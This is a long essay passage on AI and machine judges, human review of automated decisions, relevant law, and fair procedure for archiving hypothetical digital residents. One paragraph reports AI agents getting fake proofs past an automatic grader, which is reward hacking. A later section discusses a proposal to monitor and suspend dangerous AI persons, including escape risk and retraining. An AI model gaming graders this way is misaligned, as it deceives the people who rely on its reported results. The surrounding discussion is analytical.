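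| Change to the procedure | 2020 study (1,710 people) | 2021 study (5,086 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| Hearing instead of no hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Reasoning that is easy to follow | +0.31 | +0.30 |

A hearing before a machine raised participants' fairness ratings about as much as a hearing before a human did. In the second study, participants saw an algorithm that offered both a hearing and clear reasoning as about as fair as a human who offered neither. They rated a human who offered both higher still, so the result supports using machine judges mainly where the human procedure is poor.

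Chen and colleagues also looked for the causes of the gap. In the bail study, beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29 percent of it and beliefs about thoroughness for 27 percent. The feeling that the judge understood John accounted for 12 percent, and his chance to voice his arguments for 2 percent. These estimates depend on strong assumptions the experiment could not check, but they suggest that people might accept machine hearings more readily if they believed the results were accurate. Participants were rating a stranger's case, and people may react differently to losing their own.

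In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) had 1,919 American job seekers choose between pairs of hiring systems with randomly varied features. Human involvement in the decision raised the chance that someone chose a system by 27 percentage points, almost as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30 to 10 percent. The right to have a human review a rejection raised it by 16 points.

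If applicants wanted that right only to correct errors, it should have been worth roughly three times as much to them when 30 percent of qualified people were wrongly rejected as when 10 percent were, but its value hardly changed. Wang and colleagues think applicants may value the procedure partly for its own sake. Perhaps applicants didn't calculate how much more the right was worth at the higher error rate, although they clearly noticed the error rates. The descriptions also left out the chance that a second look would succeed.

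People may want a human reviewer for a less noble reason, which is that they expect to influence one more easily. *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023) proposes this explanation and reports that people with a greater desire to control their lives prefer human review more strongly. A reviewer who is open to influence would again favour residents who write well.

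People do not always prefer a human decision-maker. In *Ruled by robots* (2024), over 60 percent of participants chose an algorithm over a human to redistribute their earnings, though participants rated the humans' decisions more favourably.

Even token human review may be enough to satisfy most of the public. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two more experiments with 7,651 participants and added a human who reviews an algorithm's recommendation. Adding the reviewer closed the fairness gap even when the reviewer barely looked at the case, although among Black liberals the gap only narrowed. They warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a bad system look legitimate.

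AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada to use AI to cut the time for an unemployment benefits ruling from three hours to five minutes, with at least one human referee reviewing each recommendation. The fairness experiments suggest that claimants might be satisfied with this review even if the referee corrected nothing. The experiments measure whether people feel fairly treated, and a host could produce that feeling by paying someone to sign the rulings.

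### Answering for the decision

Kralik admits that human judges get tired, hold prejudices and make stupid mistakes. But they work in the open and have to defend their rulings personally. An appeal court can correct them, and a disciplinary commission can bring charges against them. Kralik asks how a litigant is supposed to find the people who programmed an AI judge.

A hosting company can retrain an AI judge after a bad decision, which may change its behaviour more reliably than a reprimand changes a human judge's. But the mistake need not affect anyone's reputation or salary, and if the company also runs the appeal system, outsiders may never hear about it. The company would have a stronger reason to prevent mistakes if it had to publish them and pay for each wrongful archiving. Somebody outside the company would need the power to hold it accountable in this way, even though the judge could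 still be an AI.

AI reviewers might be willing to report wrongdoing. tbreak describes a DeepMind experiment with 100 AI agents in which one found a way to get fake proofs past an automatic grader. The agents had produced 37 genuine solutions, and the trick then helped them clear the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24 percent of the agents objected. They audited the fakes, warned others and filed complaints, but had no power to stop the cheating. An AI reviewer that found that the host had falsified a log would be just as powerless if it could report only to the host.

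### Is there a right to a human decision?

According to *The right to human decision*, governments governing most of the world's population have endorsed some version of a right to have a human decide. Anyone making the moral case for it has to explain why a human should decide even when a machine would be more accurate.

The philosopher John Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2023), argues that debates about AI judges focus too much on results. A legal decision should also come with an explanation that justifies it, from someone who can answer for the decision. Tasioulas adds reciprocity, a relationship between judge and litigant as fellow citizens. He concludes that something may be lost even if a machine's decisions are correct, but not that machines can never properly replace judges.

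Human judges often fall short of this ideal. In the war-crimes experiment, the federal judges gave reasons that left out what had apparently influenced them. But a human judge at least belongs to a community that can demand a better explanation, and the judge can feel ashamed of not having one.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue for a specific form of reciprocity, in which people who judge others in a democracy are liable to judgment themselves. A judge who sends a driver to prison knows that she could one day be on trial too. Because software could never be in that position, they would keep humans as judges even if machines made fewer mistakes.

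In the hosted world, this argument favours a digital resident as judge, including an AI resident with no human original, because residents are exposed to the rule. A biological human can never be archived for missing a 90-day limit, and so is no more exposed than the overseer is. However, a resident judge would have a conflict of interest in a crowded world, because every person they restore slows them down slightly.

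Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, doubts that there is a general right to have a human decide. In Huq's view, none of four possible grounds justifies such a right: overall accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the need for individual consideration, and harmful effects on society. Humans design and train the machine, so people who demand a human decision may really be asking for human involvement at a later stage.

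Huq cites Flint, Michigan, which had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to human decisions and found far fewer defective pipes. Huq would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that also respects due process, privacy and equality. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* similarly argues that people should insist on better decisions, whoever or whatever makes them.

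In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue against replacing flawed human judges with machines, because decisions about people involve special moral and emotional considerations. Huq partly agrees and would not use machines for decisions that require ethical or morally charged judgments. An overseer makes such a judgment when it decides whether grief is a good enough reason for three months of silence, so even on Huq's view, the hardest archiving cases may be unsuitable for a machine.

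Huq also retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into her case. Her story shows why people want a human available, but Taylor was lucky to find that person, and others with the same problem may never have done so.

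A right to a human appeal does little for people who already give up small claims because lawyers cost too much. Human appeals would also be expensive in the world of a million residents, where the overseer makes 200,000 archiving decisions. If 30 percent of the archived residents appealed to a human, and each hearing took one day and cost $2,500, the 60,000 appeals would occupy 240 judges for a year and cost $150 million.

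If a fifth of the 200,000 decisions are wrong, as under the 90-day rule, the overseer has wrongly archived 40,000 residents. On the earlier assumptions, human appeals restore 9,600 of them, while automatic review by a similar model restores 12,000. A host that allowed only human appeals on principle would leave another 2,400 people in storage. Most of them would prefer an automatic review that restored them, although the article that News Arena India reprinted argues that only people who appear before a human judge get a fair hearing.

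The host could also use both, with machine review first and human appeals afterwards, and would then restore about 18,700. It could save money by sending humans only the cases in which the two models disagree, but then no human would see the 28,000 errors the models share.

A random sample is a much cheaper way to find shared errors. Human judges could rehear 100 of the 200,000 cases for $250,000. About 20 of those decisions would be wrong, and judges who caught 80 percent of the errors would find 16. Their rulings would directly restore only those 16 residents, but that many wrongful archivings in 100 cases would be strong evidence of a fault in the rule or the overseer. The host could then correct the fault and have the machines reopen every case.

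## Does the law require a human judge, and does human review work?

A host would not have to pay human judges to rehear 100 cases unless a law required it. European law restricts machine decisions about people, but most of it lets a company or a parliament automate decisions as long as a human can review them. The protection it gives people therefore depends largely on how good that review is.

### What the law says in late 2026

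Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has three exceptions. A company may fully automate a decision if it needs to for a contract with the person, or if the person explicitly consents. In both cases it must let the person state their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. An EU or national law can also authorise automated decisions if it includes suitable safeguards.

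A company might try to avoid Article 22 by putting a human at the end of the process. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had no recourse, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have made a decision. The same reasoning could also apply to a judge who signs nearly every draft a machine produces.

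The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, then loosened this part of it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The general restriction now covers only decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. An organisation can automate other significant decisions if it informs the people affected and lets them respond, contest the result and obtain human intervention. The Act treats a decision as automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", so a signature from someone who did not consider the decision should not count.

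The EU's AI Act classes AI that helps a court interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts, as high-risk, along with similar tools for settling disputes out of court. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee these systems effectively and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately. An amending law has postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

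Italy has gone further with Law 132 of 2025 (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025). Article 15 reserves for the judge every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing a ruling. It has no exception for parties who would prefer an AI judge. Article 14 lets public offices use AI only to support an official, who alone remains responsible.

The European Convention on Human Rights is older than any of these but may matter more. Article 6 guarantees a hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal established by law". In *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, Vos (2026) says that an AI can probably never be such a tribunal, but accepts that some disagree. The drafters had no reason to consider machines in 1950, so the wording alone doesn't settle the question. Vos argues that, in any case, the right to a human judge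 is so entrenched that the courts could not abandon it without new legislation.

The Council of Europe, the body behind that convention, opened a separate treaty on AI and human rights for signature in 2024. It requires effective safeguards where an AI system significantly affects someone's rights, but it does not require a human to decide. Prince notes in *AI and the evolving risks to justice* that the Council's commission on the efficiency of justice, CEPEJ, added guidelines for courts in December 2025. UNESCO also published guidelines for courts that year. Iannone (2026), a judge at the Naples appeal court, treats both sets as part of one framework with the AI Act and Italian law, although the guidelines are not binding.

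| Text | Whom it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Companies and public bodies in the EU, including courts | Human intervention on request, where a contract or consent permits automation |
| UK Act of 2025 | Organisations in the UK | Human intervention on request |
| EU AI Act | Makers and users of high-risk AI | Effective human oversight, from December 2027 |
| Italy's Law 132 | Italian judges and officials | A human makes every decision |
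| European Convention on Human Rights, Article 6 | 46 states | An independent tribunal, which may have to be human |
| Council of Europe AI treaty | States that ratify it | Safeguards, but no human judge |
| UNESCO and CEPEJ guidelines | Nobody | Advice on using AI in courts |

None of these texts would clearly protect a digital resident. The GDPR does not cover the dead, and an uploaded human whose body has died is legally dead. It does not cover an AI person either, because an AI person is not a natural person under current law. If a parliament extended the GDPR to residents, the host could still rely on the exception for contracts, because it allocates computing power under terms that each resident accepted. It would then have to provide a human review to any resident who asked for one, but a resident it had already archived could not ask.

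### Agreeing to a machine

Vos would let commercial parties choose an AI arbitrator, but he distinguishes machine decisions that both sides have chosen from those a court imposes. People in other disputes may eventually want a machine too, since it could assess damages for an injury within minutes and at little cost, while a human judge might take months or years. But he thinks the rule of law requires a human to decide unless the parties give free and fully informed consent. He leaves open whether the law should keep a final appeal to a human judge in every case.

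The Bulgarian article *AI искове, AI съдия* reports that Lord Sales said courts might accept automated rulings in small civil disputes, especially where the parties agree. Consent would protect a digital resident much less than those parties, because someone with only one possible host can hardly refuse.

The problem Vos finds hardest is distinguishing decisions that a machine makes from decisions that it only assists. AI will soon be able to advise a judge much faster than the judge can check the advice. A judge can then comply with the law by signing, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether the judge decided anything.

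### Two judges accused of delegating

Courts in the United States and Italy both faced this difficulty in 2026. The American case, Phillips v. Parlade, began in a Nevada family court. According to Yona's *No Can Sue*, Judge Mari Parlade denied five motions by T. Matthew Phillips together as frivolous because they lacked a phrase that the local rules require. Phillips said the phrase was there, but not in capital letters. He concluded that an AI system had read his motions and that the judge had not checked the result.

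This is weak evidence that AI was used, because a modern language model is unlikely to miss a phrase because of its capitals, while a simple text search or a hurried clerk might.

Phillips sued the judge in federal court. American judges are immune from lawsuits over their judicial acts, even malicious ones, so he argued that a ruling made wholly by AI was not a judicial act. On 12 August 2026 the court dismissed the case, reasoning that issuing a ruling is "clearly a normal judicial function" (quoted in Berman 2026, *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made*). The court did not decide whether Parlade had used AI. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* explains that the court also did not decide whether a judge may lawfully hand a ruling over to AI. A litigant in Phillips's position can still appeal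 in the state courts or file a disciplinary complaint.

Kralik's argument that human judges have to answer personally for their rulings needs qualifying after this case. An American judge who signed a machine's ruling without reading it might be overturned by a higher court or disciplined, but would not have to pay the loser anything.

In the Italian case, a judge in Oristano, Sardinia, left part of a chatbot's reply in a civil judgment. The passage began, in translation: "Perfect. I'll build you the reasoning paragraph in the style of a judgment." The losing company appealed, but the appeal court in Cagliari upheld the judgment in the summer of 2026. According to L'Unione Sarda's *L’AI indossa la toga*, the court held that the stray sentence did not prove that the judge had delegated interpreting the law or assessing the evidence. TVN24's *Skorzystał ze sztucznej inteligencji. Teraz sprawa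 trafiła do Sądu Najwyższego* reports that the company has since taken the case to Italy's Supreme Court.

The ruling attracted wide attention only in October, when an association of lawyers called it blatantly contradictory. La Verità's *Giudice usa l’Intelligenza artificiale, il collega lo grazia* reports that Italian courts have penalised lawyers who filed documents containing AI-invented precedents. The two situations are not quite the same, because a false precedent is an error in itself, while the sentence in the judgment was only embarrassing.

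The rest of the chatbot's reply gives the appeal court some support. It offered a paragraph consistent with the approach the judge wanted to take, which suggests the judge had already chosen one. But the case shows how hard it is to enforce Article 15. The losing party has to prove that the judge delegated the decision, and the judge holds the only record of the conversation. A more careful judge would have deleted the sentence, and the company would not have found out about the chatbot.

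Using AI only to write up a decision can cause problems too. *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, by Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, cites a 2024 study by Liu and Li of judges in Shenzhen. The judges decided the outcome first and then asked a model to justify it. Because the model always supported the judge's initial view, the judge could easily overlook errors in its reasoning.

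The English judiciary's position statement of October 2026 also lets judges use AI for assistance but not delegate to it. According to Legal Cheek, AI tools "must not determine the outcome of a case", and the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every output used in judicial work. The statement comes from Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, who used ChatGPT for part of a judgment in 2023. Birss said at the time that he already knew the answer and could tell whether ChatGPT's version was acceptable. Someone who reads the AI's answer first doesn't have their own answer to check it against.

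In February 2026 an American appeals court commented on a trial judge who had talked in an interview about using AI. The court wrote that the public must not perceive that federal judges "outsource our judgment to AI tools", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI*. A court could meet that requirement by not disclosing the tools it uses, which would make any real delegation harder to discover.

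### Why reviewers tend to agree

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) studied automation bias by having students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some students had an automated aid that was usually right but failed to report a few events. Those students noticed only 59 percent of the unreported events, while students with no aid noticed 97 percent.

Wrong AI suggestions mislead experienced professionals less than inexperienced ones, but the effect is still large. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced were correct 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent.

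Anchoring is a related effect, in which seeing a number shifts a person's own estimate towards it. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) had German legal professionals roll loaded dice before they sentenced a shoplifter. They chose about eight months on average after rolling a nine and about five after rolling a three. In a later experiment that Nielsen and colleagues cite, an arbitrary number affected sentences at least as much as precedent did. A well-written draft judgment is a far more plausible guide than dice, so it is likely to have at least as much influence.

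Dame Victoria Sharp, another senior English judge, warned in June 2026 about influences that shape a judge's answer before the judge has finished reasoning. The Justice Gap's *Senior judge warns of dangers of ‘gradual drift’ towards AI justice* reports that she fears a slow drift rather than a sudden takeover by machines. Courts would adopt standard prompts, then standard summaries and risk scores, and eventually standard outcomes. Every judge in such a court could be free from outside pressure and still reach the conclusion the summary suggests.

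People do not necessarily trust machines more than they trust other people. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last on civil servants soon after the childcare benefits scandal. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. This fits Hochman's worry about judges who read a law clerk's draft too early. It also means replacing the machine with a human assistant would not make a reviewer independent.

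### Do people overrule machines for good reasons?

Some human reviewers rarely overrule the software. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in about 0.6 percent of cases. They had little time for each person, and some feared how their superiors would react.

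American judges overrule risk scores more readily, but often with poor results. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges who could depart from an algorithm's recommendation. As Nielsen and colleagues mention, only about 10 percent of the judges outperformed the algorithm. The other 90 percent did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The successful judges seemed to make better use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and to react less to dramatic events.

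A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, is more favourable to human judges. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) compared bail decisions made with and without a risk tool's recommendation. The recommendation did not make cash bail decisions more accurate, but replacing the judge with the tool, or with a language model, would have made them less accurate. The tool was a simple scoring system and the language model is now old, so the trial is weak evidence about late-2026 models.

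Another reason these studies disagree is that it is hard to tell a judge's mistakes from deliberate leniency. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges in Virginia often gave young offenders lighter sentences than their high risk scores suggested, which helps explain why the scores did not noticeably reduce reoffending. If accuracy means predicting who will reoffend, a light sentence for a high-risk 19-year-old counts as an error, but the judge may have known the risk and thought that someone so young deserved another chance.

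Human review worked better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. A software fault gave them the wrong risk score for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. They had read the allegation and could look up the family's records, so they could check the score against other information.

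### A judge with 1,000 decisions to check

Vos imagines a judge who receives 1,000 machine decisions, and predicts that economic and time pressures will inevitably lead the judge to approve them. Checking them all would take 33 hours at two minutes each, which is less than a working week. At half an hour each it would take 500 hours, or about three months, and holding a one-day hearing for every case would take about four years. A government that bought the machine to clear a backlog is unlikely to wait that long.

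More review time does not guarantee better results, because a reviewer can also overturn correct decisions. In the table, 50 of the 1,000 decisions are wrong. The third judge catches 60 percent of these errors but also reverses 4 percent of the correct decisions. The fourth catches only half but hardly ever reverses a correct decision.

| The judge | Decisions reversed | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Wrong at the end |
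|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Reverses one in ten at random | 100 | 5 | 95 | 140 |
| Reverses whenever in doubt | 68 | 30 | 38 | 58 |
| Reverses only clear errors | 30 | 25 | 5 | 30 |

The third judge works hard and finds the most errors, but leaves more wrong decisions than the judge who signs everything. This problem gets worse as machines improve. If only five of the 1,000 decisions were wrong, the third judge would correct three of them and change about 40 correct ones to wrong ones.

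The table also shows why a reversal rate means little by itself. The second judge has the highest rate and does the most damage. A rate of zero could mean that the machine's decisions are excellent or that nobody is reading them.

Wrongly archiving someone is worse than wrongly sparing them, which does little harm to the other residents, so the two mistakes should not be weighted equally as they were above. A host should prefer the third judge, who leaves 20 people wrongly archived, to the fourth, who leaves 25.

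### Losing the ability to check

Lord Sales warned in November 2026 that the more often a machine is right, the more tempted human reviewers will be to accept its answers, so they may gradually come to approve them without checking. According to *AI искове, AI съдия*, he added that judges who stop researching, analysing and writing will lose their critical abilities.

The next generation of lawyers may never acquire the skills needed to review AI's work. In Legal Cheek's *AI risks de-skilling the next generation of lawyers, warns Supreme Court justice* (2026), Lord Sales describes how a trainee reads 50 cases, slowly learns which ones matter, then drafts a note that someone senior critiques. A firm that gives this work to AI saves money now, but may later have nobody who can tell when the AI is wrong. He suggests that some lawyers may need to train without it. A reader's comment on the article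 objects that this would hold junior lawyers back, because they will work with AI throughout their careers and need to learn how to assess it.

Few studies have examined whether judges lose skill when they use AI, but there is some evidence from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced specialists in Poland whose clinics had introduced AI for colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without AI, the share of colonoscopies in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4 percent before AI was introduced to 22.4 percent in the months afterwards. The study was not a randomised experiment, so changes in the patients or the workload may explain part of the fall.

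If an overseer has decided every case in the hosted world from the beginning, no human or resident has ever decided one alone, so the skill might never have developed. A host that wanted competent reviewers would have to train them on past cases with the overseer's answers removed.

### What makes a review real

The easiest way to improve human review may be to have reviewers make their own judgment before they see the AI's. Agudo and colleagues (2024) had volunteers judge defendants with help from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice made them less accurate, especially when they saw it before making their own judgment. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) also found that people relied less on bad advice when they had to think first, for instance by giving their own answer. Their participants disliked the versions that worked best, so a court that chose software based on its judges' preferences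 might choose a less effective one.

A judge who decides each case first takes nearly as long as one working without a machine. As a compromise, the judge could decide a random 50 of the 1,000 cases without seeing the machine's answer. At half an hour each, that would take 25 hours. It would give the court a fair comparison between judge and machine and help the judge stay in practice.

The reviewer also needs the evidence, because a machine's summary may leave out a fact that would change the result. Nielsen and colleagues suggest software that keeps the whole document on the screen and highlights the important passages. It could also show several of a model's answers side by side, so that a judge sees where they differ. They suspect that judges will turn to AI mostly in hard cases, where the judge is least sure and the model may be most likely to fail. An ordinary chatbot hides that risk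 by giving one confident answer. The recommended software also makes it easier to keep records of a model's answers, and such a record would have been useful to the Cagliari court.

Reviewers need authority as well as information. The AI Act will require users of high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Polish clerks were formally allowed to change a result, but a clerk who expects trouble for doing so will rarely do it. A host could protect its reviewers with fixed terms and a salary that doesn't depend on how many decisions they approve.

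To find out whether reviewers are paying attention, a court could plant errors. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage. If a court hid 50 realistic wrong decisions among the 1,000 and the judge found 30, it could estimate that the judge catches about 60 percent of similar errors. A second reviewer could recheck the judge's other reversals to count the correct decisions the judge had wrongly overturned. Someone would have to remove the planted cases before they took effect, and reviewers would still miss kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

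Few legal rules require such proof. Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He proposed requiring agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they use an algorithm. British ministers could introduce such a requirement for some decisions, because the 2025 Act lets them specify in regulations what counts as meaningful human involvement. For example, they could specify that a review does not count if the reviewer has less than ten minutes per case or finds fewer than half of the planted errors.

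## What procedure would be fair to a digital resident facing archiving?

Even a reviewer who catches every planted error can act too late to help. *The Constitutional Minimum for the Termination of Welfare Benefits* (1969) describes a mother in New York whose landlady wrongly told officials that her husband visited every night. The officials stopped her benefits and did not give her a hearing until four months later. By then she had fallen behind on the rent, and she and her four small children had lost their flat. A host that archives residents before holding their hearings would do much the same, and the residents would also be unable to attend.

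### How much procedure is due?

The US Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) required officials to hold a hearing before stopping someone's welfare payments, because recipients may have nothing else to live on while they contest the decision. The hearing can be simpler than a trial, but officials must tell recipients the reasons in advance and let them speak in person, question hostile witnesses and bring a lawyer. The person deciding must be impartial, have had no part in the original decision, and give reasons for the ruling.

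Six years later the court refused the same protection to a man named Eldridge. Officials had stopped his disability benefits after reading medical reports. Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, set out the test that is still standard in the US for deciding how much procedure is due. A court weighs what the person stands to lose against the government's interest, including the cost of more procedure. It also considers how likely the existing procedure is to go wrong and how much a further safeguard would help.

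Powell thought Eldridge could wait more than a year for his hearing because Eldridge would get back pay if he won, and because medical reports are fairly reliable evidence. The two sides disagreed about how often officials made mistakes, since reviewers had reversed 58.6 percent of one group of appealed decisions but only 3.3 percent of decisions overall. In a dissent, Justice Brennan pointed out that Eldridge's family had already lost their house and furniture and were sleeping in one bed.

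The test resembles Learned Hand's negligence formula, in that a safeguard is worth having if it costs less than the harm it will probably prevent. Under the 90-day rule, hearings for all 250 inactive residents would cost $625,000, at $2,500 each. If the hearings caught 80 percent of the 50 mistakes, they would spare 40 people from being wrongly archived, at $15,625 per person. A host that refused to pay would have to argue that years of a resident's life are worth less than $15,625.

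| | Slowing everyone to 0.8 speed | Archiving one resident | Deleting one resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the resident loses | A fifth of their running time | All running time until a restart, and those years with other people | Everything |
| Risk of error | Low, because nobody judges individuals | High under a rule like the 90-day limit | Any error is permanent |
| What the host gains | 250 units of computing power | One unit | The cost of storing one file |
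| Procedure due | Notice, and a chance to object to the policy | A full hearing beforehand | A full hearing and every appeal beforehand |

If the host slows only one resident because of something they did, it must judge an individual. A written objection and a quick appeal might be enough, because the host can make up lost running time much as the government can pay back benefits it wrongly withheld. A resident who wrongly spent a year at half speed could spend the next year at one and a half times normal speed.

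Compensation works less well after archiving. A resident who has lost two years could run at double speed for the next two and so experience four years in four. But extra speed can't let a parent see the two years of a daughter's childhood they missed, so archiving is closer to the welfare case than to Eldridge's. Deleting a file saves the host so little that I doubt any procedure could make it fair to delete someone against their will because of a shortage.

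The test has weaknesses when a host applies it to its own procedures. Powell wrote that courts should give substantial weight to the good-faith judgment of the officials who designed a procedure, but a company that saves money by archiving people has not earned that trust. He also wrote that the risk of error in ordinary cases should shape the procedure, "not the rare exceptions", and the residents whom the 90-day rule wrongly catches are such exceptions.

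### A procedure for dangerous AI persons

Alexander and Simon have proposed a procedure for suspending AI persons who endanger humans. In the first stage, a specialised AI system that is not itself a person would monitor AI persons for published signs of danger and could suspend one quickly but only temporarily. Their example of such a system is Scientist AI, a design proposed by Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero. AI persons would also promise to report themselves if they noticed dangerous goals developing.

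A board of humans and AI persons would then review the case and decide whether to restart the suspended person. Because that person cannot speak, an agent would speak for them. Each AI person could choose a human or AI agent in advance, and the board would appoint one for anyone who had not. The person might also attend in a secure virtual space if there was little risk of escape. At each later regular review, the government might have to show, for instance, that no new alignment technique could make the person safe.

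If the AI person had already done serious harm, a trial would follow the suspension. The burden of proof would be higher, because the punishment might include deletion.

The best feature of this proposal is that the machine can stop people, as a police officer can, but does not make the final decision about them. Scientist AI is an odd candidate for this role, though, because the role would let it switch off other minds, while Bengio's design would give it as few ways as possible to influence the world.

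False alarms could be a serious problem too. If ten of a million AI persons were dangerous, a monitor that detected all ten but also raised a false alarm about one in every 1,000 harmless ones would suspend about 1,010 people, roughly 1,000 of them harmless. Alexander and Simon accept that predicting danger may be the most controversial part of their proposal. A short mistaken suspension may be tolerable for the sake of preventing mass murder, but the board would have to review the 1,010 cases quickly.

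### When nobody is in danger

Emergencies are a good reason to act before a hearing. In the welfare case, the US Supreme Court accepted that officials may sometimes do this when the public is at risk, for example by seizing food unfit to eat. A crowded host has no such emergency, because it can slow everyone down while the hearings take place. A shortage alone therefore doesn't justify suspension before review, the first step of Alexander and Simon's procedure.

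Delaying archiving until appeals are decided reduces everyone's running time. If 75 of the 250 residents appeal and keep running for 60 days, 1,075 people share 1,000 units, and each loses about four days of experience. Powell worried that the cost of similar protections might come "out of the pockets of the deserving". He also expected most people to demand a hearing if their benefits continued until it was over. If all 250 residents appealed, each person would lose 12 days, which is still very little compared with the years a wrongly archived resident could lose.

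The reason for a suspension also affects how it can end. A dangerous AI person can return when somebody finds a way to make them safe, and a resident archived because of a shortage can return when there is room. But a resident archived for working too little cannot work while in storage, so their record will still show 98 hours in fifty years. If a host archives people for low contribution at all, it needs to set the length of the term at the start.

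Alexander and Simon also consider compulsory retraining for dangerous AI persons, under the strictest court supervision. For a resident who works too little, the equivalent would be altering their mind until they wanted to work more. A host that needs computing power has no right to do that.

### From notice to decision

The overseer has to give the resident notice of the rule, the evidence and the ways to object. A resident in mourning, like the one who went silent for 95 days after their partner died, may not read it, so the notice should also go to their agent and perhaps to a friend.

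The length of the notice period depends on whose clock the host uses. Two weeks by an outside clock is 38 years for a resident running at 1,000 times human speed, and less than three and a half hours for one running at a hundredth of human speed. A sensible rule would require at least two weeks on both clocks, because the resident needs time to think and a human agent needs time to work.

The resident and the agent must then see the evidence, including any evidence of a shortage. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* concludes that demand, rather than computing power, will probably limit how many digital minds there are. That forecast covers the whole economy, so a single host could still run short, but the host should have to show its capacity and explain why it can't buy more.

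Stored copies could provide evidence that no human court has. In *The Age of Em*, a book about a future economy of emulated people, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) estimates that they could afford to save a copy of themselves at least every five minutes of their own time. His chapter *Rules* suggests using a copy from just before an event to find out what somebody knew or intended. This could help a resident prove that they meant to work the missing two hours. But running the copy would create a second person, and somebody would then have to decide what happened to that person.

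Residents may also not want the host to read about their grief. Hanson suggests that an isolated copy of a police officer could examine private files, report only whether there was a violation, and then end. A host could check an excuse the same way, using an AI system that is not a person instead of a copied officer. The system would read the resident's messages and report only whether the bereavement was real.

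The resident should be running during the hearing, at a speed that lets them follow it. The host should have to prove its case by "clear and convincing evidence." Alexander and Simon cite a US rule that requires this standard before a state commits someone to a psychiatric hospital, and archiving is at least as serious. Under that standard, 95 days of silence would show that the resident was inactive, but not that they had abandoned their place.

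The overseer's written reasons should respond to what the resident said and explain why the host could not slow all residents down or have them take turns instead. Otherwise, the overseer could correctly explain why the resident met the 90-day limit without considering whether archiving anyone was necessary.

### Appealing before the file goes into storage

An archived resident cannot appeal, so either the archiving has to wait or somebody else has to bring the appeal. The United Kingdom faced a milder version of this problem under its "deport first; appeal later" policy, which let the government remove people before their human rights appeals. According to the UKSC Blog's *New judgment* (2017), the UK Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the policy because appellants abroad had no adequate way to give live evidence. In August 2025 the UK government announced the scheme's extension from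 eight countries to 23. The scheme now uses video links, but an archived resident could not use one because they would not be running.

A 2025 guide by the European Court of Human Rights explains when a remedy after the harm is sufficient. The court accepted one for a woman whose medical records one public body had disclosed to another. It rejected one for people who wanted to hold a public event but could get a ruling only after the planned date. If someone faces deportation to a country where they risk torture, an appeal must automatically put the deportation on hold.

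A *Case Note* on De Souza Ribeiro v. France adds that an appeal against removal need not have this automatic effect unless the removal could cause "irreversible damage". Deletion plainly could cause such damage, but archiving is more debatable. A host's lawyer would emphasise that the host can restart the file, while the resident's agent would emphasise that the host cannot give back the missed years. The agent would have the better argument unless the pause was very short.

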